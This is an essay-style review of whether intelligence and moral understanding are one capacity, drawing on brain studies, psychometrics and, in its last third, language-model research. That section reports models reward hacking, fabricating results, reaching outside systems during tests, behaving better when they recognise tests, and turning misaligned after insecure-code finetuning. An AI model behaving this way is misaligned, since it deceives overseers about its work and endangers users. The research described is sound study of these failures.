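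Brain scans have not found a part of the brain used only for moral judgement. *How does morality work in the brain?* reports that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is consistently active when people make moral judgements, but this region also helps to process emotion and represent other people's intentions. Meta-analyses cited in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* found that moral thinking uses some of the same areas as empathy. Moral judgement therefore seems to depend on general-purpose networks.

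This supports the view that morality is not a special sense, but it does not show that moral understanding and intelligence are one capacity. People use the same hands to play the piano and to tie knots, but can be good at one and bad at the other. Finding a brain region that was active only during moral judgement would not have proved that moral understanding is separate from intelligence either. Literate people have a small brain area that responds especially to written words, yet nobody can read without using vision and language.

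Brain scans of psychopaths are even less help. Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, describes 38 studies of the structure of psychopaths' brains, in which 64% of the 791 reported effects were null. In 45 reviews of such research, on average only 9% of the effects mentioned were null. The reviews therefore make the evidence for a brain abnormality look far stronger than it is. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, which pooled scans of psychopaths making moral judgements, calls its findings preliminary because there were so few studies.

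### Half of a double dissociation

A double dissociation would require people with normal intelligence but poor moral understanding, and others with the reverse. Most psychopaths do not clearly belong to the first group, because their moral judgements are close to normal. EVR does not belong to it either, since he answered moral questions very well, and his case instead separates moral knowledge from conduct. Anderson's two patients are much better candidates, and *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes another patient with good cognitive performance and disordered conduct after a frontal injury in childhood. But these are only a few people, and their injuries may have damaged more than their moral understanding.

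One pair of patient groups does show opposite results on moral dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were less willing than others to harm one person to save several. People with ventromedial damage are more willing. The contrast suggests that different parts of the brain have opposite effects on such judgements. It is not a double dissociation between intelligence and moral understanding, because neither answer to the dilemmas is a failure to understand morality.

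Young children are the best candidates for the second group. A three-year-old who can hardly count knows that a teacher's permission would not make it all right to pull someone's hair. So some moral understanding requires very little general reasoning. The same child could not see what was wrong with Bacon taking money from litigants and then ruling against them, and quite possibly nobody could without a fair amount of intelligence.

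Researchers could look for adults with intellectual disabilities who understand moral cases better than their general reasoning would predict. The usual tests would probably miss them, because a high score depends on following a complicated story and giving an articulate reason. For the same reason, the tests may overrate a fluent psychopath who has learned what people say about right and wrong. A fairer test would be whether an observer notices when one person cheats another in an unfamiliar game, and whether the observer objects with nothing to gain by it.

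## Reasoning ability, moral judgement and conduct in the general population

Most people have neither a brain injury nor psychopathy, and they differ only by degrees. If intelligence and moral understanding were one capacity, people who reason better should also be better at judging right and wrong. If Socrates was right that knowledge governs conduct, they should behave better too. Psychologists have tested both predictions, mostly by measuring correlations.

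A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if high scores on one measure do not tend to go with either high or low scores on the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one measure, that is, of the differences between people, that the other accounts for. Suppose intelligence and moral reasoning correlate at 0.3:

$$r^2 = 0.3^2 = 0.09$$

Intelligence then accounts for 9% of the variance in moral reasoning. If you picked two people at random, the more intelligent one would be the better moral reasoner about 60% of the time. The two measures are therefore related but distinct.

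Imperfect tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If chance accounts for 20% of the variance in scores on one test and 30% on the other, a true correlation of 0.4 will show up as 0.3. We also can't tell from a correlation whether intelligence improves people's morals or whether good schools improve both.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Kohlberg thought people need increasingly sophisticated reasoning to reach his higher stages, and in 1984 he estimated the correlation between moral reasoning and intelligence at .30 to .50. His interviews were slow to score, so the psychologist James Rest turned them into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test.

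One story in the Defining Issues Test is about a dying woman in terrible pain who asks her doctor for enough morphine to end her life. People rate twelve considerations, such as whether only God should decide when a life ends, and rank the most important. The test does not score their decision about what the doctor should do. The main score depends on how highly they rank considerations from Kohlberg's top stages, which do not include the one about God.

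This seems unfair to a theologian who has thought hard about the sanctity of life. However, Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of zero between religiosity and scores on the test. The studies measured religiosity in very different ways, from churchgoing to knowledge of the Bible.

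The correlation for academic ability was .24 across 18 studies with 6,992 participants, so ability accounts for about 6% of the variance. Only a few of the studies used an intelligence test. Thirteen used college entrance scores or grades, and grades depend on diligence as well as intelligence.

Even this modest correlation may have little to do with morality. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, Sanders et al. (1995) found that adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability scored higher on the Defining Issues Test than college freshmen four or five years older. The adolescents' advantage appeared to come from their verbal ability, and Sanders et al. could not confirm that the test measures anything else. Stephen Thoma and other defenders of the test replied that its scores carry information that verbal ability cannot explain.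 As Corcoran and colleagues note, the test requires the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old, so some overlap with verbal ability is inevitable.

Controlling for verbal ability might also remove part of what we want to measure. Four of the six abilities on Hills's list involve following an explanation or giving a reason, which is hard for people with poor language skills. However, people taking the test only have to recognise an important consideration when they read it, so someone who is good at spotting sophisticated sentences might rank the right ones highly even if they would never think of them unprompted.

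Simpler tests avoid this problem. In *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) told 129 German children aged six to eight picture stories about stealing sweets, hiding someone's things, refusing to share and picking on another child. More intelligent children did not give more moral reasons or expect the wrongdoer to feel worse. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of this research, criticizes the researchers for interviewing some children at home and others at school. The sample was also too small to rule out a correlation of about .15. Still, the result fits the evidence from three-year-olds that judging simple moral cases takes little general reasoning.

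Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that, in two samples, more intelligent people endorsed all the moral values measured less strongly. This does not show that they understood morality less well, because a person who can think of exceptions may hesitate to agree strongly with any general principle.

### Generosity and honesty

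Almost every Swedish man born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when he enlisted for military service. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) linked the scores of 1.2 million people to tax records of charitable gifts, electoral rolls and car registrations. They also compared the twins in 5,890 pairs to allow for the effects of upbringing. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for a man who scored one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher.

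| Behaviour | All the men | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | +41% | +26% |
| Voting | +30% | +11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | +14% | +13% |

These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 men with average scores gave to charity, about 14 in 100 men with the higher score would. Income, education and family situation explained little of the difference between twins. In the published version, Elinder and Erixson (2025) add that general intelligence predicted these behaviours better than more specific abilities.

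This is the best evidence that intelligent people behave better, but the pairs include fraternal twins, who differ genetically, so some other inherited trait could still be responsible. The election was for the European Parliament, and people who find politics easy to follow may vote because it interests them. Giving is the clearest case of helping others, but in a much smaller study, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found almost no correlation (.01) between IQ and how much 662 people said they had donated in the past year.

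Laboratory games give researchers more control over what giving costs, but the results conflict. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger, who must accept the split. In this and similar games, Elinder and Erixson count four studies in which more intelligent players were less generous, three in which they were more generous and two that found no difference.

The experiment in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection* suggests a reason for the disagreement. It divided players by how well they resisted tempting wrong answers to short puzzles. Reflective players cared less about equal shares than impulsive ones, but gave significantly more when giving cost them nothing. They may have been better at noticing when they could help someone for free, but no more willing to make a sacrifice.

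Something similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because a cheat can expect retaliation. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes research in which more intelligent groups cooperated no more than others at first but learned to reciprocate over time. When the game was likely to end sooner, the groups did not differ significantly. Self-interest could explain this pattern, as it explains the honesty of Kant's shopkeeper.

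In Bradley Ruffle and Yossi Tobol's IZA paper *Are you clever enough to tell the truth*, 427 Israeli soldiers rolled a die in private and reported the number, with an incentive to lie. Individual lies could not be detected, but honest reports of a fair die should average about 3.5, so a higher average suggests that some members of a group lied. Honesty correlated strikingly with cognitive ability, which is harder to explain by self-interest unless the cleverer soldiers suspected they could be caught.

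### Violence

Men with lower scores on the Swedish enlistment test are more likely to have a conviction for violence. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) followed 700,514 men. Those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the rest.

Brothers share much of their background, so the researchers also compared them with each other. The coefficient for ability fell from −0.19 in the ordinary comparison to −0.10 between full brothers. For a man with a 6.6% risk of conviction, one more point on the ability scale is associated with a risk of about 4.5% if the coefficient is −0.19 and about 5.4% if it is −0.10. Errors in the test explain part of the fall, but family background probably explains some of it too.

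*People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 131 studies in which intelligence and aggression correlated at between −.09 and −.20, so intelligence accounted for between 1% and 4% of the variance in aggression. The link was mainly with impulsive rather than planned violence. A man who punches someone in a rage may know that it is wrong, so his problem may be self-control rather than moral judgement.

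Hutten et al. combined 101 studies and found that offenders scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than other people on cognitive tests. But the gap largely disappeared when the comparison group was patients who had not offended, which suggests that the low scores reflect poor mental health in general.

Conviction records also miss offenders who are clever enough not to get caught, and we can learn little about bribery from a study of assault and robbery. Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate people for one's own ends, may be a better guide to calculated wrongdoing. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between Machiavellianism and intelligence.

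### Professors of ethics

Intelligence tests do not measure moral knowledge, so low correlations between test scores and conduct do not directly contradict Socrates. Studying professors of ethics, who spend their working lives thinking about right and wrong, tests his claim more directly.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects about matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and eating meat. They also checked voting records and recorded who answered emails that seemed to come from students. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue.

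Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, about the same as the 38% for all the professors together. If the belief had much effect on what people ate, the ethicists as a group should have eaten noticeably less meat, even though someone who thinks it is bad to eat meat regularly can consistently eat it occasionally.

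In a 2019 paper, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, the ethicists behaved no better than other professors on nearly all issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists both held stricter views and reported eating less meat. The gap between ethicists' views on eating meat and their behavior in the American study may therefore depend on local conditions, such as how easy it is to find a good meal without meat.

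Socrates could say that ethicists have only opinions about what is good, but to show this he would again need a test of knowledge that does not depend on conduct. A simpler explanation is that a career in ethics adds little to what most professors already know about keeping promises and answering emails. Where it does add something, as with the ethics of eating meat, the effect on conduct is uncertain.

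Unlike these surveys, an experiment can show what would have happened if the same people had never studied ethics. In a study published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students at a Californian university to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, which covered 495 of the students.

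In the meat group, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards. In the charity group, it stayed at 52%. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group.

So a moral argument can change what people do, at least slightly and temporarily, but it is less clear that the students' new beliefs were responsible. If the only students who changed their diet were the extra 14% who now called factory-farmed meat unethical, they would have had to give up almost all the meat they were buying to produce a fall of 7 percentage points. Some may have, but it seems more likely that students who already disapproved became more determined, or that others lost their appetite for meat after the video. Hume would expect the class to work by making students feel something for the animals, and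 the experiment did not separate the effect of the argument from the effect of that feeling.

### Whether the reasons come afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral reasoning rarely produces moral judgements. He argued that people judge by quick intuition, usually emotional, and then search for reasons to support the judgement, as a lawyer does for a client. On this view, greater intelligence would mostly give people better arguments for what they already felt. But Haidt allowed that people change one another's intuitions by talking, which could help explain the effect of the discussion class.

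Jonathan Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. The three researchers told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said it was wrong. When they mentioned the danger of birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, a response Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Some said they could not explain why it was wrong but simply knew that it was.

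Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people do not believe the story. A student told that the siblings suffered no harm may reasonably doubt it, or think they took a terrible risk and were lucky, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. Others thought incest was wrong whether or not it did any harm, which is also a reason to condemn it. After the researchers set aside everyone with either kind of reason and asked the rest about apparent inconsistencies, one person out of 53 was clearly dumbfounded.

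This criticism greatly weakens Haidt's example, but it may go too far. Cillian McHugh and colleagues pointed out that agreeing with a principle when a researcher presents it does not show that the principle led to the verdict. In their studies, people who endorsed a principle about harm often failed to mention it when asked for their reasons, or did not apply it consistently. They still found some dumbfounding under stricter criteria.

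Haidt also had experimental evidence that feelings can produce moral judgements. In 2005 he and Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word. Participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly if the description contained the word, and a few condemned a student who was only choosing topics for a discussion. However, a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust unrelated to the act being judged makes moral judgements harsher by only about 0.11 standard deviations, and that the effect disappears after a correction for unpublished studies. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a review in which Joshua May and colleagues also consider the claim that gut feelings are central to moral judgement poorly supported.

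A person who is truly dumbfounded may still understand something. A chess master often sees that a move is bad before working out why, because years of play and study have taught her to recognise bad moves. The woman in Sliwa's example, who notices that a joke is cruel before she can explain why, may be in the same position. To find out whether a quick moral verdict is a trained perception or a prejudice, we would have to know how the person came to it and whether it changes when the facts do.

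### Measuring wisdom

If intelligence tests leave out most of what makes people judge and act well, researchers may be able to measure the missing part directly. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues gave Americans letters to an advice column and stories about conflicts between groups, then asked what would happen next and why. Raters scored the answers for features such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's points of view, expecting change and looking for a compromise.

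Wise reasoning of this kind is only weakly related to intelligence. In a 2013 study of a random sample of Americans, Grossmann's team also found that wiser reasoners were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, after allowing for verbal ability, whereas more intelligent people were no happier than others. This is good evidence that the two measures capture different things. It does not show that the wise reasoners were morally better, because a skilled negotiator for a criminal gang also needs to see the other side's view and find compromises.

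Other researchers have tried to include morality by measuring what Aristotle called practical wisdom. Catherine Darnell, Blaine Fowers and Kristján Kristjánsson (2022) combined tests of four things: noticing what is morally important in a situation, weighing conflicting demands, having moral ideals that matter to one's identity, and keeping one's emotions in proportion. They reported that a single underlying trait could account for the correlations between these scores, and that people with more of it did more to help others.

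The philosopher Christian Miller doubts that one ability could cover so many different tasks. Noticing that a friend is upset and staying calm in an argument might be separate skills that we call by one name. As with *g*, statistics alone cannot show whether there is one ability or several, because scores on separate skills can rise together if the same parents and teachers encouraged all of them. The test also includes moral ideals, which makes it less surprising that high scorers help others, since people who care about being good would probably help more even if they were no wiser.

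How wisely people reason also depends on the situation. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people in long-term relationships to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own. The difference disappeared when they considered their own problem from an outsider's point of view.

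## What language models show about competence and values

Language models, too, can judge other people's choices well and still choose badly in their own work. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers then train it further by showing it good answers or rewarding it for giving them.

Researchers have measured whether models answer moral questions correctly, whether they give reasons that carry over to new cases, and whether they behave well when a task gives them an incentive not to. Doing well on one of these measures is poor evidence that a model will do well on the others.

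### Moral questions with accepted answers

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. These scores had a correlation of .82 with the models' scores on ETHICS, a set of questions about everyday moral cases. That is about the same as the correlation between American students' mathematics scores on two rival college entrance exams. By this measure, moral knowledge was hardly distinct from general ability.

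The models in that study are now far behind the best, but size still helps by at least one standard. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of imaginary crashes in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another. Takemoto measured the distance $D$ between each model's priorities and the average priorities of people who had faced similar choices online. If $S$ is the model's size, measured by how many adjustable numbers it contains, then roughly

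$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. But a model can agree with the average person and still be wrong. People in the original survey tended to spare those of high social status over the homeless, so a model that matched them perfectly would do the same.

Much of this moral knowledge seems to come from the text models are trained on. Many models trained only to predict text do poorly on *ETHICS* questions when asked directly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for the set of answers that fit together best, without using any answers from humans. With this method, the same models did better than versions trained as chatbots.

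### Reasons that carry over to new cases

A model could choose the right answers without being able to explain them. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models' reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas against more than 23,000 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, such as mentioning a particular consideration or weighing a trade-off. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, code and science predicted how well its reasoning met the criteria. This looks like good evidence that moral reasoning is a separate ability.

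In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underrates the models because the philosophers wrote lists of considerations while the models wrote open-ended answers. They asked models to write lists too, and scored both the lists and the open-ended answers out of 100 against the philosophers' criteria.

| Model | Its list | Its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
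| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |

The frontier models listed most of the considerations the philosophers thought relevant. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, wrote a list about as good as theirs, so listing considerations may not require much judgement. A long list can also include the right considerations by covering nearly everything. The small model did much worse than the frontier models when it had to organise its points into an answer, which is closer to what a person with a real dilemma needs.

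Kohlberg's stages distinguish even less between models. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that all 13 models it covers reasoned at his top two stages, with averages from 5.00 to 6.00. Critics suspect that such tests mainly measure verbal ability in people, and this concern applies especially to language models, whose verbal ability is very high.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but it is competent only if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations (philosopher and co-author Joshua May, quoted in UAB Reporter, 2026). The main difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text (*Anthropomorphism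 in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

One proposed test gives models unfamiliar cases in which familiar patterns would mislead. In a case of artificial insemination within a family, for example, a model that only matched patterns might object to incest even though nobody commits it. Another proposed test changes one detail at a time. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, so that detail should change the model's answer, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not.

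This comes close to testing Hills's six abilities. Today's models can easily follow and rephrase an explanation of why a sales tax is unfair to the poor, but Hills's example is published and may be in their training data, so their success with it is weak evidence that they have these abilities. A better test is whether they would conclude, for the right reason, that a similar fee nobody has written about is unfair.

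The results so far are mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify what is morally relevant, weigh it, and notice when they needed more information. The models generally did better than ordinary people on standard stories that made the moral issues obvious, but several did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details obscured those issues. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Zhu and Lazar cite another study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%.

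A person who changed her mind about a killing because of the labels would not understand why it was wrong. But people are inconsistent too. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements. By Hills's standard, models have a good deal of moral understanding, though it is less reliable than their fluency suggests. May sets a stricter standard and does not think current models are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

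*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as imitating moral reasoning without "stable underlying commitments". Hills's list does not require such commitments. Even a model that passed every test Haas and colleagues propose might not act on its answers.

### Cheating on a task

Developers often train models by rewarding them when they pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program works. A model may then learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The evaluation organisation METR found models doing this by exploiting bugs in its scoring code. According to its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed that they knew users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked.

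In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often current models cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
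| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two models with the lowest rates here are among the most capable publicly available, while Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models. Someone who saw only this table might conclude that more intelligent models are more honest.

Other evidence does not support that conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden code without breaking certain rules. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend with capability. When a mistake had made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

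*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) correlated models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behavior, including whether they would blackmail someone or leak secrets in a fictional story. The table shows these results alongside two from Ren and colleagues. A positive number means more capable models did better.

| Measure | Study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
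| Answering everyday moral questions | Ren and colleagues | .82 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Ren and colleagues | −.67 |
| Completing customer-service tasks | Wang and colleagues | .60 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, 21 models | Wang and colleagues | −.44 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, 40 models | Wang and colleagues | −.16 |

The last two figures are too uncertain to show that capability makes models behave worse. But capability did not improve conduct the way it improved moral knowledge and task success. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar.

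A model can look virtuous in such tests because it is incompetent. LLaMA 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on a measure of how much of a harmful task a model completes, but it was also among the weakest on graduate-level science questions. Wang and colleagues point out that the measure counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe.

Differences in training are the most likely explanation for the range in Gray Swan's results. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company as saying that models often learn reward hacking in training. The best evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which compared two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built from the same base. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and it cheated in 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero, which was trained by reward alone, cheated in 13.9%. The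 training differed in several ways, so this does not prove that rewards were responsible, but both models had learned from the same text.

Opportunity also affects how often models cheat. When Thaman made the shortcuts harder to use, cheating fell by 88%, with no loss of success at the tasks. Some models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

These models may not always know that their cheating is wrong. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed by the rules. R1-Zero once invented the results of an experiment and handed in an empty file, which it described in its written reasoning as producing a valid submission under time pressure. Bacon may have told himself something similar about customary gifts. Socrates could call this ignorance, although training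 may itself have produced the ignorance because it favours the reward. In other cases, the institute saw a model consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead, which is harder to explain as ignorance.

A low rate of cheating also doesn't by itself show that a model has good values, because the model may be behaving well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If that explains some of its good behaviour, the model resembles Kant's self-interested shopkeeper and may behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

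### How one fault spreads

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model in one habit can change its conduct in other areas, which suggests that its values are connected to one another and to its knowledge. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of answering requests for code with code that contained security holes, without telling the user. The examples did not mention ethics.

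Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave what they classed as misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The finetuned model said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned, so the security holes alone did not cause the misalignment in the original experiment. The model seems to have learned from the difference between helping someone and betraying them, which it could do only if it could already tell the two apart.

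Later studies suggest how this happens. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 40%. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that they called a "toxic persona", which was also strong when a model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. A model trained on millions of stories has learned what kinds of people there are and how they talk. Training it to betray users in one way may make it act more like the kind of person who would do that, which would also affect its other answers.

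Reward hacking can also lead to worse behaviour. The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model on harmless examples of cheating made it more willing to cheat in ways that required serious harm. Thaman describes an Anthropic study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive and to sabotage work in some tests. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%.

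The effect has limits. Betley's model gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time on a larger set of questions chosen in advance, and most of the open models the researchers tried showed a weaker effect. The OpenAI team could reverse the effect by training on a few hundred good examples. The experiments show that a model's faults are connected with one another, as Aristotle thought the virtues were. But they don't show that these faults are connected with a lack of intelligence, since a model needs moral knowledge to work out what a malicious character would say.

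### Whether capable models come to want the same things

Michael Smith once claimed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a limited kind of convergence in language models. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes from a list of 500, asked which it preferred, and looked for a scale of value that would explain its choices. More capable models chose more consistently. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they were more likely to prefer A to C. Their preferences were also more similar from model to model.

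This convergence may come from similar training, which is a simpler explanation than better reasoning leading models to the truth about what is valuable. Developers train their models on much the same text and in much the same way. If more capable models absorb more of that text, they will agree more closely, including where it is wrong. The preferences themselves also make it hard to believe that the models are converging on the truth. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o valued the lives of people in some countries several times more than those of people in others, and valued its own continued wellbeing above that of many humans.

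It is also unclear how much such choices reveal about what a model wants, since Oh and Demberg found that the labels on the options can affect moral choices. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by training it to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. If a modest amount of training can replace a model's preferences, its intelligence did not determine them.

### Minds that learned morality from human writing

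One can make a good case from these results that intelligence and values belong together. Models learned right and wrong from the same text, and by the same process, as they learned chemistry. Training a model on code can also change its answers about human life. These findings are roughly what we would expect if Railton is right about a common root, and they count against the idea that a developer can attach any goal to a finished intelligence and leave everything else unchanged.

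Someone who thinks intelligence and moral understanding are separable can reply that the same knowledge supports good and bad conduct equally well. DeepSeek's two models started from the same base and cheated at very different rates, and Betley's model became malicious while still knowing what malice is. The connections inside a model make some changes of character easier than others, but they do not make good changes easier than bad ones. This reply seems right about conduct, but it does not address the common origin of moral and factual knowledge.

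For minds that learn from human writing, greater intelligence probably brings greater moral knowledge, because that writing is full of moral judgements and a better learner picks up more of them. A capable model that scores poorly for conduct has probably learned the relevant rule, so a high score in ethics is little reason to trust a model with a task it could cheat on.

Some intelligent minds might never acquire moral knowledge. A machine that learned only from physics experiments, or from collecting rewards in a game, would have no human judgements to absorb. Researchers could learn more by training a capable model on text stripped of all praise, blame and talk of duty, and seeing whether it concluded that cruelty was wrong. Clarke and Price would expect a good enough reasoner to reach that conclusion, while Hume would expect it to learn a great deal about pain without learning anything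 about vice.

Today's models don't refute Hume either, even if they judge well without feeling anything. Smith's blind man applies colour words accurately, but those words have their meaning because other people see colours. Similarly, models learned to call things cruel from people who were appalled by cruelty.
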